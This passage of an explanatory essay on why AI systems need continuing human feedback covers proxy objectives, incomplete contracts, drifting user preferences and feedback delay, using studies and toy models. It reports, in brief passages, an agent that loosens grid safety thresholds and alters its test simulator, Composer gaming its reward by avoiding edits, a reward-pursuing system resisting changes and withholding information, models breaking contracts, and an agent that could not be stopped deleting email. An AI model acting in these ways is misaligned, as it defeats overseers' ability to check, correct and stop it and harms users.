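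With both safeguards, Proposition 5 guarantees convergence to the best possible state. At each review, the person includes the most and least sensitive attributes in the objective, and the system keeps the others unchanged. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the designers could first include revenue and well-being. The system trades one for the other until the site reaches (5, 1, 7, 5), with a utility of 18. They then include engagement and diversity, and the site reaches the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5). If they had left the original instruction in place, the site would have ended at a utility of 14.1.

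### When the person's values change as well

All of this holds for one utility function that never changes. A system given the complete function on the first day would go to (5, 5, 5, 5), stay there and need no reviews. So the model alone supports continuing feedback only when the proxy leaves something out.

Now suppose the designers' values change so that community well-being counts double and utility becomes A + B + C + 2D. The site is still at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is now worth 25, but a site at roughly (3.8, 3.8, 3.8, 7.6) would be worth 26.5. Even the system with the complete original objective no longer produces the best site. It can't discover this by looking at the site, because the site hasn't changed, so it can learn about the new values only from the designers.

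The old objective still includes all four attributes, and only their weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call this a tradeoff proxy in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their example is an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant, with an objective that rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that reward both will still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. When the set of possible states is bounded, a tradeoff proxy can bring the person's utility down to a given level or below if and only if a state that bad exists on the frontier, where raising one attribute requires lowering another. If the recommender site's designers included all four attributes but gave revenue and engagement ten times the weight of the others, the system would settle at a utility of 15.5,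 again below the starting point of 16.

Cross and colleagues prove that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, but they don't estimate how often training would produce one. The harm from a stale objective depends on how far the person's values have moved. When well-being comes to count double, the designers miss about 6% of what they could have had, compared with 29% when the system optimises A + B to the end. If well-being came to count ten times as much, they would get 65 out of a possible 101. A modest change in values can therefore do much less damage than a serious omission from the objective, so the case for frequent feedback is weaker when the objective is nearly complete and the user's values change slowly.

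### What the person has to know

For the repair to work, the person must see the state of the world at each review, know which attributes matter most at that point and send the right new proxy. The person must also still be able to replace the proxy or switch the system off, which is premise 5. The model leaves out delay, noise and bias in the person's answers.

People use proxies because some of what they care about is hard to measure. Neth objects that the repair assumes they can measure it. Over time, the updated proxy may have to include any of the attributes, and choosing between them requires knowing the sensitivity of each one. He asks why designers who could measure all that would use a proxy.

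One answer is that a review needs much less frequent measurement than a proxy does. The system uses the proxy to score every recommendation, perhaps millions a day, and nobody can measure community well-being that often. But a survey of users every few months could still show that well-being has collapsed. The objection is stronger for attributes that nobody can measure even occasionally, or that decline too slowly for anyone to notice.

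Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which is to run the system on the best available proxy, stop it when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. The person needs only a general sense of whether life is improving. Designers who checked the recommender site every week would see utility rise from 16.0 to 17.8, 19.1, 19.9 and 20.0, and would stop the system when utility fell to 19.5. They would end up half a point below the best possible result, without measuring any sensitivities. Stopping early also has some theoretical support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a system with very little information about what people want can still do better than an uninformed one if it optimises weakly enough.

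But as Neth acknowledges, harm may show up late, and things may get worse for reasons unrelated to the system. The rule can also fail when values change. When well-being came to count double, nothing about the site got worse, so designers waiting for a decline would have had no reason to act.

Seeing the state is also not enough if the person misunderstands how the system's actions lead to it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward function that the supervisor expects to produce the safe outcome makes the agent press the unsafe switch, and the supervisor would reject any reward function that worked. Changing the reward function can't help until somebody corrects the supervisor's belief. Mechergui and Sreedharan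 conclude that the agent should try to infer which outcomes the person expects, using the reward function as evidence.

The person may not need to know any sensitivities if comparing outcomes is enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that keeps the original proxy and adds a correction learned from people's comparisons of pairs of the system's behaviours. The method keeps the correction close to zero where the proxy already ranks a pair as people do, and adjusts the correction where the proxy ranks the pair the wrong way round. The designers of the recommender site would then only have to recognise that they prefer last month's site to this month's, without working out that diversity had become seven times as important as revenue.

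### Contracts that the parties complete later

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one person hires another, the ideal agreement is a complete contingent contract, which specifies the reward for every action in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to a reward function that gives the right score in every situation, and argues that both are unattainable for similar reasons. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't think of every contingency, and thinking of more takes time and money. Some contingencies are impossible to describe clearly or to verify afterwards, just as developers have no known way to make a system learn some of the things they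 want.

Marklund and colleagues estimate how much a designer would have to specify. Their lower bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed in case the first ones prove unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The estimate is probably too high, because people's wishes have more pattern than the proof assumes. In the basic version, learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows the system to generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

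Contracts may also be incomplete on purpose. Parties who know they will learn more later may do better to leave some terms open and plan to renegotiate than to settle everything on poor information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to developers who plan from the start to revise a reward function. This part of the comparison best supports continuing feedback because it treats later revision as part of a sensible design, even when nobody made a mistake at the beginning. It applies equally whether the new information is about the world or about what the person wants.

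Updating the objective works only if the parties can safely wait for the information they need. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that runs the software for a power grid and loses points for every outage. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that tests its code. Operators can usually rule out a trick like this once they spot it, but that may not happen until after a blackout. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the agent would then have left the safe neighbourhood before the first review.

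Economists have also found reasons to use weaker incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmström and Milgrom on teachers, whose pupils' test scores are easier to measure than their success in teaching creative problem-solving. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less of everything else, so a fixed salary may be better. For the recommender site, this would mean rewarding the system less for revenue, or not at all, as long as nobody can reward it for well-being.

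Human contracts also have implied terms, supplied by law and custom, which a reward function lacks. Suppose an employer pays someone to carry boxes across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing the implied terms and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect any robust solution to AI alignment to need a system that can predict, as the worker does, what the community around it would condemn.

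Such a system would need less feedback, since nobody would have to tell it about vases. But law and custom mainly cover what people owe one another and leave most personal choices open. The restaurant owner's assistant could not have learned from any social norm that she now wanted a plan on one card instead of a story.

The comparison with contracts is weakest where the two sides' interests differ. A human contractor can demand payment for agreeing to new terms, and the old contract sets the starting point for bargaining. An AI system has no wages to protect, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system pursuing its stated reward could have a similar reason to resist changes, and might withhold information that people would use to rewrite that reward. Current language models are also unreliable parties to ordinary agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*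 (2026), models that negotiated contracts with one another left out contingencies they could easily have put into words, did worse than a simple strategy of gradual concessions, and broke the contracts when doing so benefited them. The test did not include renegotiation, so it is unclear whether models are better at revising agreements than at keeping them.

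## Which kinds of feedback reveal that someone's preferences have changed

A system can learn in several ways that someone's preferences have changed, as those of the recommender site's designers did. Suppose Avery has a household robot, and her favourite drink changes from herbal tea to coffee. The robot can ask what she would like before it fetches anything. She can correct it after it brings the wrong drink. It can also notice that she keeps letting her tea go cold. Or the developer can collect reactions from thousands of households and periodically retrain the model that runs every robot.

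Each source has a different weakness. Questions work only if the robot asks them, and corrections come only after a mistake. The robot can observe Avery's behaviour without any effort from Avery, but that behaviour can have as many explanations as the burger order did. Retraining changes the model for everyone, so it works better for changes that many people share than for a change in one person's taste.

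### A confident assistant does not ask

An assistant normally asks when it is unsure, but it is usually still confident in its record of a preference that has since changed. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user named Avery requests her favourite drink. The first time, the agent has no information about her, so it asks what she likes and records her answer, herbal tea. When she makes the same request after her taste changes, the agent finds its note and fetches herbal tea without asking. It could repeat this mistake indefinitely, because neither the request nor the note gives it a reason to doubt the preference.

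The agent that Liang and colleagues propose therefore uses both questions and corrections. It searches its notes on the user, asks a question if it still can't tell what to do, and then acts. If the user objects, a language model checks whether the objection contains personal information. If it does, the agent rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

### How many mistakes each kind of feedback prevents

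Liang and colleagues support this design with two propositions. Proposition 1 covers tasks that seem clear to the agent, so it never asks. Without corrections after the agent acts, the expected number of mistakes is Ω(*T*), so it grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks, *T*. If the agent updates its notes after the first mistake following each change in the user's preferences, the expected number is O(*K*), at most proportional to the largest number of times those preferences change, *K*.

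The proof involves a user whose preference changes from one option to another at a random point. Suppose there are 100 tasks. Without corrections, the agent's choices can't depend on when the change happened, so it can only guess when to switch. Its best guess is halfway through, which leads to 25 mistakes on average. An agent that never switches makes about 50, and an agent that receives a correction makes one.

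Questions can still help against drift, despite the proposition. An agent halfway through those 100 tasks has an even chance of being wrong whatever it does, so if it knew that preferences could change, it would have good reason to ask. If it asked before every tenth task, starting with the first, whether the old preference still held, it would ask ten questions and make 4.5 mistakes on average. The weakness is therefore the rule of asking only when the notes contain no answer, which treats an old note as being as reliable as a new one.

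Proposition 2 covers the opposite case, in which preferences stay the same but a fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous. Without questions, mistakes grow at least in proportion to γ*T*. If the agent can ask *k* questions before each ambiguous task, each with *m* possible answers, the expected number of mistakes falls to O(γ*T* ÷ *m*ᵏ). This optimistically assumes that every answer divides the remaining chance of a mistake by *m*. If 16 drinks were equally likely, a question with four answers would still leave four drinks, so the chance of a wrong guess would fall only from 15/16 to 3/4.

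The combined bound is O(*K* + γ*T* ÷ *m*ᵏ). Suppose a user sets 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are ambiguous, and changes preferences five times. With four-answer questions, the expression inside the bound is 5 + 200 ÷ 4ᵏ.

| Questions per ambiguous task | Mistakes from changes | Mistakes from ambiguity | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 200 | 205 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
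| 3 | 5 | 3.1 | 8.1 |

Asking more questions reduces only the mistakes caused by ambiguity. The five mistakes caused by changes remain, and there are only five because each correction arrives immediately and fixes everything the change affected. Real changes often affect more than one correction can fix. If Avery has also started to want her cups on a low shelf, learning that she now drinks coffee won't help the robot put them away. A more realistic count would be one mistake for each separate preference that changed.

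### A four-phase test

Liang and colleagues then tested four agents on simulated users. In the household tasks, 40 users asked a robot to fetch or put away objects. Their preferences depended on the situation and were deliberately unusual, so that the agents couldn't guess them from common sense. One user, Alex, liked black coffee but wanted herbal tea when drowsy. In the shopping tasks, 20 users asked for products such as cameras and laptops. The agent had to choose one of three products or buy nothing, and any product with even one unacceptable feature was a wrong choice.

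In the first phase, the agents started with no notes and learned about the users from whatever feedback their design allowed. The second phase tested them on new tasks without feedback. In the third phase, the original tasks returned but the users' preferences had changed, and the agents could again learn from feedback. The fourth phase tested them on the new preferences, again without feedback. Each phase had 1,200 household tasks and 900 shopping tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in the two test phases.

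| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory and questions | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory and corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory and both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After people's preferences changed, agents did almost as well with corrections alone as with corrections and questions together. The difference was half a point in the household tasks, which is within the margin of error, and 3.4 points in shopping. Questions helped more at the beginning, when an agent without them had to guess wrongly before it could learn anything.

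Memory without corrections had opposite effects in the two kinds of task. After the preferences changed, the agent that could only ask questions scored 9 points below the agent with no memory in the household tasks, but 29 points above it in shopping. The way the preferences changed may explain the difference. The researchers reversed the household preferences, so old notes pointed to the wrong choice. Alex, for example, now wanted an energy drink when drowsy. They redrew the shopping preferences at random, which could leave some old notes correct. The household result also exaggerates the harm of stale notes, because the new preferences must have been easier to guess. The agent with no memory had learned nothing, yet its score rose from 32.3% to 44.8% after the change.

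The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. When Liang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead, it made more use of corrections but did not make up for their absence. In the household tasks after the change, the agent with corrections alone reached 77.1%, while the agent with questions alone still did worse (35.1%) than the one with no memory (44.8%).

### Corrections from real people

A language model also played the users, though in the shopping tasks a simple program judged the purchases and gave the corrections. When the robot brings herbal tea after her preference changes, the simulated Avery replies, "You might not know that I changed my previous preference for herbal tea," and asks for coffee. A real person is more likely to say "not this one" or to drink the tea. The simulated users also responded to every mistake before the next task and never got tired of doing so.

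The proofs also assume that answers are truthful. But people in the kidney study sometimes answered the same question differently within 22 minutes, so some corrections in practice will be mistakes. If Avery absent-mindedly asks for coffee once, an agent that rewrites its note will bring her coffee the next day too, and will again be confident and wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't handle inconsistent feedback, and suggest future agents could ask when a correction conflicts with information they already have. Asking "just today, or from now on?" would also help distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one.

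The simulation may differ most from ordinary use in how often people give feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1% to 3% of chatbot users are willing to give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down. An assistant that waited for an explicit correction would often wait a long time, so it matters whether assistants can recognise less direct signs that preferences have changed.

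### Reactions and life events

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants can learn users' preferences from their reactions in *Why Bother Me Again?*. Four simulated users, modelled on characters from television comedies, each had 99 sessions with an assistant over four months. The users had preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before sending a message, and these could differ between work and private life. They never stated these preferences, but they complained or were pleased about what the assistant did. Each user changed five preferences after the assistant's actions had unwelcome consequences.

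An assistant passed the test for a changed preference only if it chose correctly both before and after the change. With no memory, assistants passed 11.2% of the time. The pass rate rose to 25.4% with a single file of notes that they read in full, but was only 11% to 15% with three systems that search a larger store for relevant passages. When the researchers told the assistants the current preference, the pass rate was 98.3%. The assistants could therefore choose the right behaviour almost every time when told the preference, but they rarely worked it out from the reactions.

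In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder from the assistant. All the memory systems had stored the objection. When sending reminders came up again, one of the search systems found the old reminder but not the objection to it, and the others found records of past events but not the preference. The assistant chose to contact the user often, which the user disliked. Assistants with the notes file could see the objection, but they often applied a work preference to private life or the reverse. On preferences that differed between the two, they did worse than assistants with no memory (14.4% against 21.8%).

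A life event is a less direct sign, because it may come before the person has reacted to anything. The restaurant owner's fire was one such event. Li and colleagues tested 25 models in *HorizonBench*, and the best answered only 52.8% of questions correctly. Searching the conversation history lowered accuracy for every model they tried it on. A question about what someone wants from a pep talk is unlikely to share keywords with a conversation about a fire, and keyword search found the conversation about the relevant event only 18.5% of the time, slightly less often than picking passages at random (22.1%).

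An assistant could ask about preferences after every important event. To set a realistic rate of change for their simulated users, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 real people over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences that took place, between two and five of the ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that measure, an assistant that asked after every such experience would find no large change about five times in six. Asking could be worthwhile before an expensive decision, but it would be annoying before a minor one, such as buying a cup of coffee.

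Even an assistant that has noticed a change can be misled by how the user phrases a request. Chao and colleagues tested models on outdated facts with three kinds of question. For a user who cycled to work before breaking a leg, they asked directly whether the user still did, asked for a bicycle maintenance plan as if the user still did, and asked for a commuting plan without mentioning bicycles. The best model handled 55.2% of all such questions correctly. Models often accepted the false assumption in the second kind of question, and people who have not yet thought through the consequences of a broken leg may well make that assumption themselves.

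Ordinary activity on shopping and delivery apps can also reveal changed preferences, but most of that activity is irrelevant. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models with 56 simulated users and more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, disappear or change between tasks. Evidence of these preferences is scattered through conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews, mixed with misleading actions that reveal nothing about what the user prefers. With the full history available but without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 46% of the tasks on average and succeeded in all four attempts on only 27% of them. These scores also depend on how well a model uses the apps, so they do not measure how often it missed a change.

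### New instructions during a task

People can also correct an agent before it has finished. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. About 60% of the way through, the user added, revised or withdrew a requirement.

Explicit messages of this kind help a great deal. When the user revised the request, most models almost never reached the right result without the new message. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. Nearly all the improvement came in roughly the first ten, and the success rate then levelled off, so the remaining failures were not simply due to a lack of time.

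An agent can receive a correction and still act on the old request. In one case, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the journey should start at a place called Randyland. One agent received the message but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. Another succeeded by changing the form and recalculating the route. An agent corrected in the middle of a task therefore has to revise any work that relied on the old request.

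Zou and colleagues made this test by splitting complete requests into a first message that was incomplete or wrong and later messages that repaired it, so the users did not actually change their minds. A person who does change direction may also want the agent to undo something it has already done, which is harder than finishing an incomplete request.

### Giving recent preferences more weight

The assistant described so far adapts by changing its notes, not its underlying model. Developers can also train the model on people's comparisons of answers. Standard methods treat every comparison as equally informative, whether it is a day or a year old. If preferences have changed, the old comparisons contradict the new ones, and these methods treat the contradiction as noise.

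*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward that depends on time. The probability that a person at time *t* prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is σ(*r*(*a*, *t*) − *r*(*b*, *t*)), where *r* is the reward and σ converts the difference into a probability. To estimate the current reward, the paper weights each comparison in training by ρⁿ, where *n* is how many time steps older it is than the newest comparison and ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.95, the value used in several of the experiments, a comparison 14 steps old counts about half as much as a new one.

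Suppose a developer has collected one comparison at each of 100 steps, and the preference reversed 20 steps ago. With equal weights, 80 comparisons support the old preference and 20 support the new one. If each comparison instead loses 5% of its weight per step (ρ = 0.95), the new preference has about 65% of the total weight. Even with this weighting, the new preference gains the majority only 14 steps after the reversal, compared with more than 80 steps under equal weights.

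Son and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama 2 with simulated drift. In one experiment, the preferred answers to questions about world affairs moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The weighted method predicted the latest preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard methods. When preferences reversed suddenly and recently, the gap reached 20 points. When preferences had not changed, the weighted method did as well as the standard one.

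They also prove that, for a simplified class of models, the loss from imperfect learning is at most on the order of *d* × √*B* ÷ *n*^¼, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of features in the model, *B* is the total amount of drift and *n* is now the number of comparisons. If the drift quadruples, the bound doubles, and returning the bound to its earlier level takes 16 times as much data. The best value of ρ in the proof depends on *B*, which developers would not know in advance. In a small artificial test, however, any ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy.

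The method needs the date of every comparison and weights each one by its age alone, so it can't distinguish a lasting change from a recent run of unusual answers. Many values and opinions fluctuate around a settled level. For these, old answers are still good evidence, and discounting them wastes information. The method suits cases where developers have independent reasons to think a change will last.

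### Learning from dissatisfaction

Developers also need recent judgements, and complaints in ordinary conversations are one source. In a set of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-4 identified dissatisfied users in about 12% and satisfied users in 5%. *DRIFT* trains models on the conversations with dissatisfied users. It has the current model write a new answer in light of the user's complaint, then trains the model to prefer the new answer to the one the user complained about. It repeats this process with the improved model.

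The method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test of difficult real requests from 55.1 to 58.4 after one round. The user never sees the new answer, so the method assumes it is better. The model's answers improved in general, but the results don't show that it could keep up with changes in a person's preferences, because the method used a fixed collection of conversations and did not follow anyone over time.

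A complaint shows that an answer failed, but often not why. Avery might complain about her tea because she now prefers coffee or because the tea is cold. A developer learns even less from silence, and about 83% of the conversations expressed neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction. When an assistant serves one person, a complaint about something that person used to like is better evidence of change than a complaint about something new, but the assistant needs a record of what they liked before to recognise it.

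### Retraining on live use

Some developers now retrain on users' reactions within hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its code-completion model and collect the data for the next training step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The company also retrains Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how each cycle turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from live use into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it before release. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't show how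 much of them came from following changes in what programmers wanted rather than from writing better code. Retraining on everyone's reactions will miss a change in one programmer's taste unless many others share it.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward function. A question from a trained assistant therefore doesn't always mean it is unsure what the user wants. Rewarding user approval has a similar weakness, because a model can earn approval by flattery.

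Fast retraining also depends on users responding quickly. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. They expect the feedback to become clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But if a user's wishes change soon after a task begins, the agent may spend hours on work the user no longer wants.

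## How the expected harm grows as feedback weakens

Premise 4 is that the weaker the feedback, the longer a system acts on a stale preference and the larger the error grows. The error usually does grow as feedback weakens, but no single formula gives how much. Halving the amount of feedback can quadruple the error, raise it by about 50%, or barely change it, depending on how the preference changes and what is wrong with the feedback.

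### Five ways for feedback to be weak

Suppose an AI system compiles a weekly news digest for a reader who has just moved to a new city. Her feedback can be weak in five ways.

| Property | What it measures | Example of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often she gives feedback | She comments once every three months |
| Delay | The time from her comment to a change in the digest | The change appears two issues later |
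| Accuracy | How closely her comment matches what she wants | She rates stories without reading them |
| Coverage | How much of what she cares about she can comment on | She can rate topics but not the length of the digest |
| Power | Whether her comment can stop or redirect the system | The system logs her complaint and changes nothing |

Strength in one property of feedback often can't make up for weakness in another. The alignment director at Meta who told an agent to stop deleting her email gave prompt, accurate and repeated feedback, but it couldn't stop the agent until she reached her computer.

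### A preference that moves between reviews

The following model is a simple illustration and does not come from a published paper. As the reader gets to know the city, the number of local stories she wants rises by *v* per week. Every δ weeks, she reviews the digest and says exactly how many she wants. The system starts using that number *d* weeks later and keeps using it until the next correction takes effect.

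Her answer is therefore *d* weeks old when the system starts using it and *d* + δ weeks old when the system drops it. Over that time the error grows from *vd* to *v*(*d* + δ), and the average squared error is

*v*²(*d*² + *d*δ + δ²/3).

Because the error is squared, a digest with two stories too few counts as four times as bad as a digest with one too few.

Her preference might instead move up or down at random each week. Some of these moves cancel out, so if each week adds a variance of σ², the average squared error is σ²(*d* + δ/2). The table uses *v* = 1 and σ² = 1.

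| Weeks between reviews | Delay in weeks | Error, steady change | Error, random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.33 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.33 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 17.33 | 4.0 |

With no delay, doubling the interval between reviews quadruples the error if the preference moves steadily, but only doubles it if the preference wanders or makes rare, sudden jumps. With jumps, the error doubles because the system is wrong by a fixed amount for twice as long.

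Delay sets a minimum error. With a one-week delay, even continuous feedback from the reader would leave a squared error of 1 under either kind of change, which is worse than weekly reviews with no delay. A developer whose system takes a week to act on comments would therefore gain more from shortening the delay than from asking for more comments.

Corrections that sometimes fail can do more damage than corrections that are less frequent. Suppose the reader reviews the digest every week, but each correction has only an even chance of taking effect. On average, half her corrections work, as if she had reviewed the digest every other week. But several failures in a row sometimes leave the system with a very old number, and these long gaps account for most of the average error. With steady change, the error is 13 times what it would be if every correction worked, compared with 4 times for a reliable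 review every other week.

Feedback that never covers some preferences is worse still. If ten of her preferences move steadily and she can comment on only nine of them each week, the squared errors on those nine add up to about 3. The squared error on the tenth reaches 100 after ten weeks and keeps growing.

Two features of the model limit what it shows about real systems. A system that detected the steady rise could extrapolate it and need much less feedback, but extrapolation would not help with random wandering. Many preferences also fluctuate around a settled level, as the survey evidence on values suggests, and weaker feedback does limited harm for these. If the number of local stories she wants varies around five with a variance of 1, a very old report is no better than a random draw from her past wishes. Acting on it gives an average squared error of 2, which does not grow as the report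 gets older. A system that ignored the report and always included five stories would have an average squared error of only 1.

### Noisy reports

So far the reader has always said exactly what she wants. Now suppose she reports every week, but each report contains a random error with a variance of 1. The system can reduce the noise by averaging her last *n* reports, but the average then includes older reports. If her preference moves by *c* between reports, the average is out of date by *c*(*n* − 1)/2, so the expected squared error just after a report is

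1/*n* + (*c*(*n* − 1)/2)².

| Reports averaged | Error when *c* = 0.1 | Error when *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 3.66 |

With slow drift (*c* = 0.1), averaging six reports gives the lowest possible error, 0.23. When the drift is twice as fast, averaging four is best, and the lowest possible error rises to 0.34.

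With the same figures, if she reports half as often, her preference moves twice as far between reports and the error rises by about half. It would quadruple if her reports were perfectly accurate. The increase is smaller because much of the error was already due to noise in her reports, and because the system partly makes up for less frequent reports by averaging fewer of them.

This requires the system to know roughly how fast her preference moves. Compared with a system that uses only her latest report, one that averages 20 reports does about as badly under slow drift and more than three times as badly under fast drift. Developers who use a long history to make a system steady can therefore cause it to act on outdated preferences, which is the problem feedback was meant to prevent.

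### Published bounds for a changing environment

Researchers in online learning, which studies systems that make repeated decisions and learn from the results, have analysed the same trade-off in general terms. They measure regret, the total extra loss compared with making the best decision every time. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) limit how much the loss from each option can change in total over *T* decisions. They call this limit the variation budget, *V*, and ask how well any method could do within it.

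A rough calculation shows how regret depends on *V*. Suppose the system forgets everything after every *m* decisions and starts again. Learning from scratch typically adds about √*m* to the regret in each block of *m* decisions, or *T*/√*m* in total. Relying on out-of-date information within blocks adds about *mV* in total. The sum is smallest when *m* is about (*T*/*V*)^⅔, which gives a total regret of the order *V*^⅓*T*^⅔ and an average regret per decision of about (*V*/*T*)^⅓.

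Doubling the rate of change therefore raises this average by only about 26%, whereas doubling *v* in the tracking model quadrupled the error. The results differ because the two models define change and loss differently, and because the online learner adjusts its memory to the rate of change while the reader's digest keeps a fixed schedule. Son and colleagues proved a bound for training on drifting preferences that lies between these two results, since it doubles when drift quadruples.

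The calculation also shows why feedback has to continue. If preferences never change, average regret falls towards zero as decisions accumulate, so a system could eventually stop learning. But when the total change *V* grows in proportion to the number of decisions *T*, *V*/*T* stays constant and so does average regret. More data of the same kind will not remove this regret, and it will rise if the system stops using feedback.

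These bounds assume that the system receives some feedback after every decision, so they describe the harm from changing objectives but not the harm from missing or late feedback.

### Late corrections can make things worse

In the tracking model, a late correction leaves the system out of date but still moves it in the right direction. Control theory shows that a system responding to old measurements of its own error can instead overshoot, and that with strong enough corrections the error can grow without limit. A similar delay can make people overshoot when they turn up the heat in a slow shower, feel no change and turn it up again.

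Suppose the reader loses interest in local politics and suddenly wants ten fewer stories about it in each issue. The system corrects the full error she reports, but her comment on one issue arrives too late to affect the next.

| Issue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories above what she wants | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Issue 3 is exactly right. But the system then receives her complaint about issue 2, which went out before the first correction took effect, and cuts another ten stories. The cycle repeats indefinitely, although every report is accurate and she has changed her mind only once. If the system corrected by 20% more than the error she reported, the swings would keep growing.

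The usual remedy is to correct only part of the error. With this delay, the error shrinks toward zero if each correction is smaller than the error she reports, and the system avoids overshooting if each correction is at most a quarter of it. With corrections of a quarter, the excess falls from 10 to 7.5 in issue 3, 5 in issue 4 and about 1 in issue 7. Delay therefore prolongs the error for the reader, both because each comment arrives late and because the system has to respond to it cautiously.

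A system can avoid most of this if it records which issue each comment refers to. The record would show that the complaint about issue 2 described a problem the system had already fixed. Control engineers have used this idea since the 1950s, in a design called the Smith predictor, but it works only if the system can predict the effect of corrections that have not yet taken effect. This is easy when the correction changes the number of stories and harder when a user has told an agent to "be less formal."

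### Feedback that is wrong in the same direction

Averaging more reports reduces random error, because the errors cancel out, but it does not reduce bias. If the reader's preference is stable but her reports are always half a story too high, averaging 100 of them reduces the squared error from noise to 0.01 and leaves 0.25 from the bias.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies a system that learns from comparisons between pairs of options. The comparisons are biased in only a fraction α of cases, where they may favour the worse option. Two possible worlds differ only in what the person wants in those cases. In one world, each of these comparisons favours the better option with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. The system does not know which world it is in, and γ measures how much it loses by acting as if it were in the wrong one.

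Theorem 1 is that after *n* comparisons, any learning method must, in at least one of the worlds, expect to lose at least

(γ/4) × exp(−*n*ακ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε).

If 5% of cases are biased and ε is 0.1, κ is about 0.081 and the guaranteed minimum loss falls to a tenth of its starting value after about 570 comparisons. Because this minimum loss shrinks quickly as comparisons accumulate, the formula alone doesn't support the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

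Theorem 2 gives a way to reduce the loss. If something flags the biased cases, the system can concentrate on them, and it needs to draw about log(γ/η) ÷ (2αε²) cases to bring the expected loss down to η. With the same figures, cutting the loss to a tenth of γ takes about 2,300 cases, about 115 of them from the biased group. If the flag finds only half the biased cases, the total doubles.

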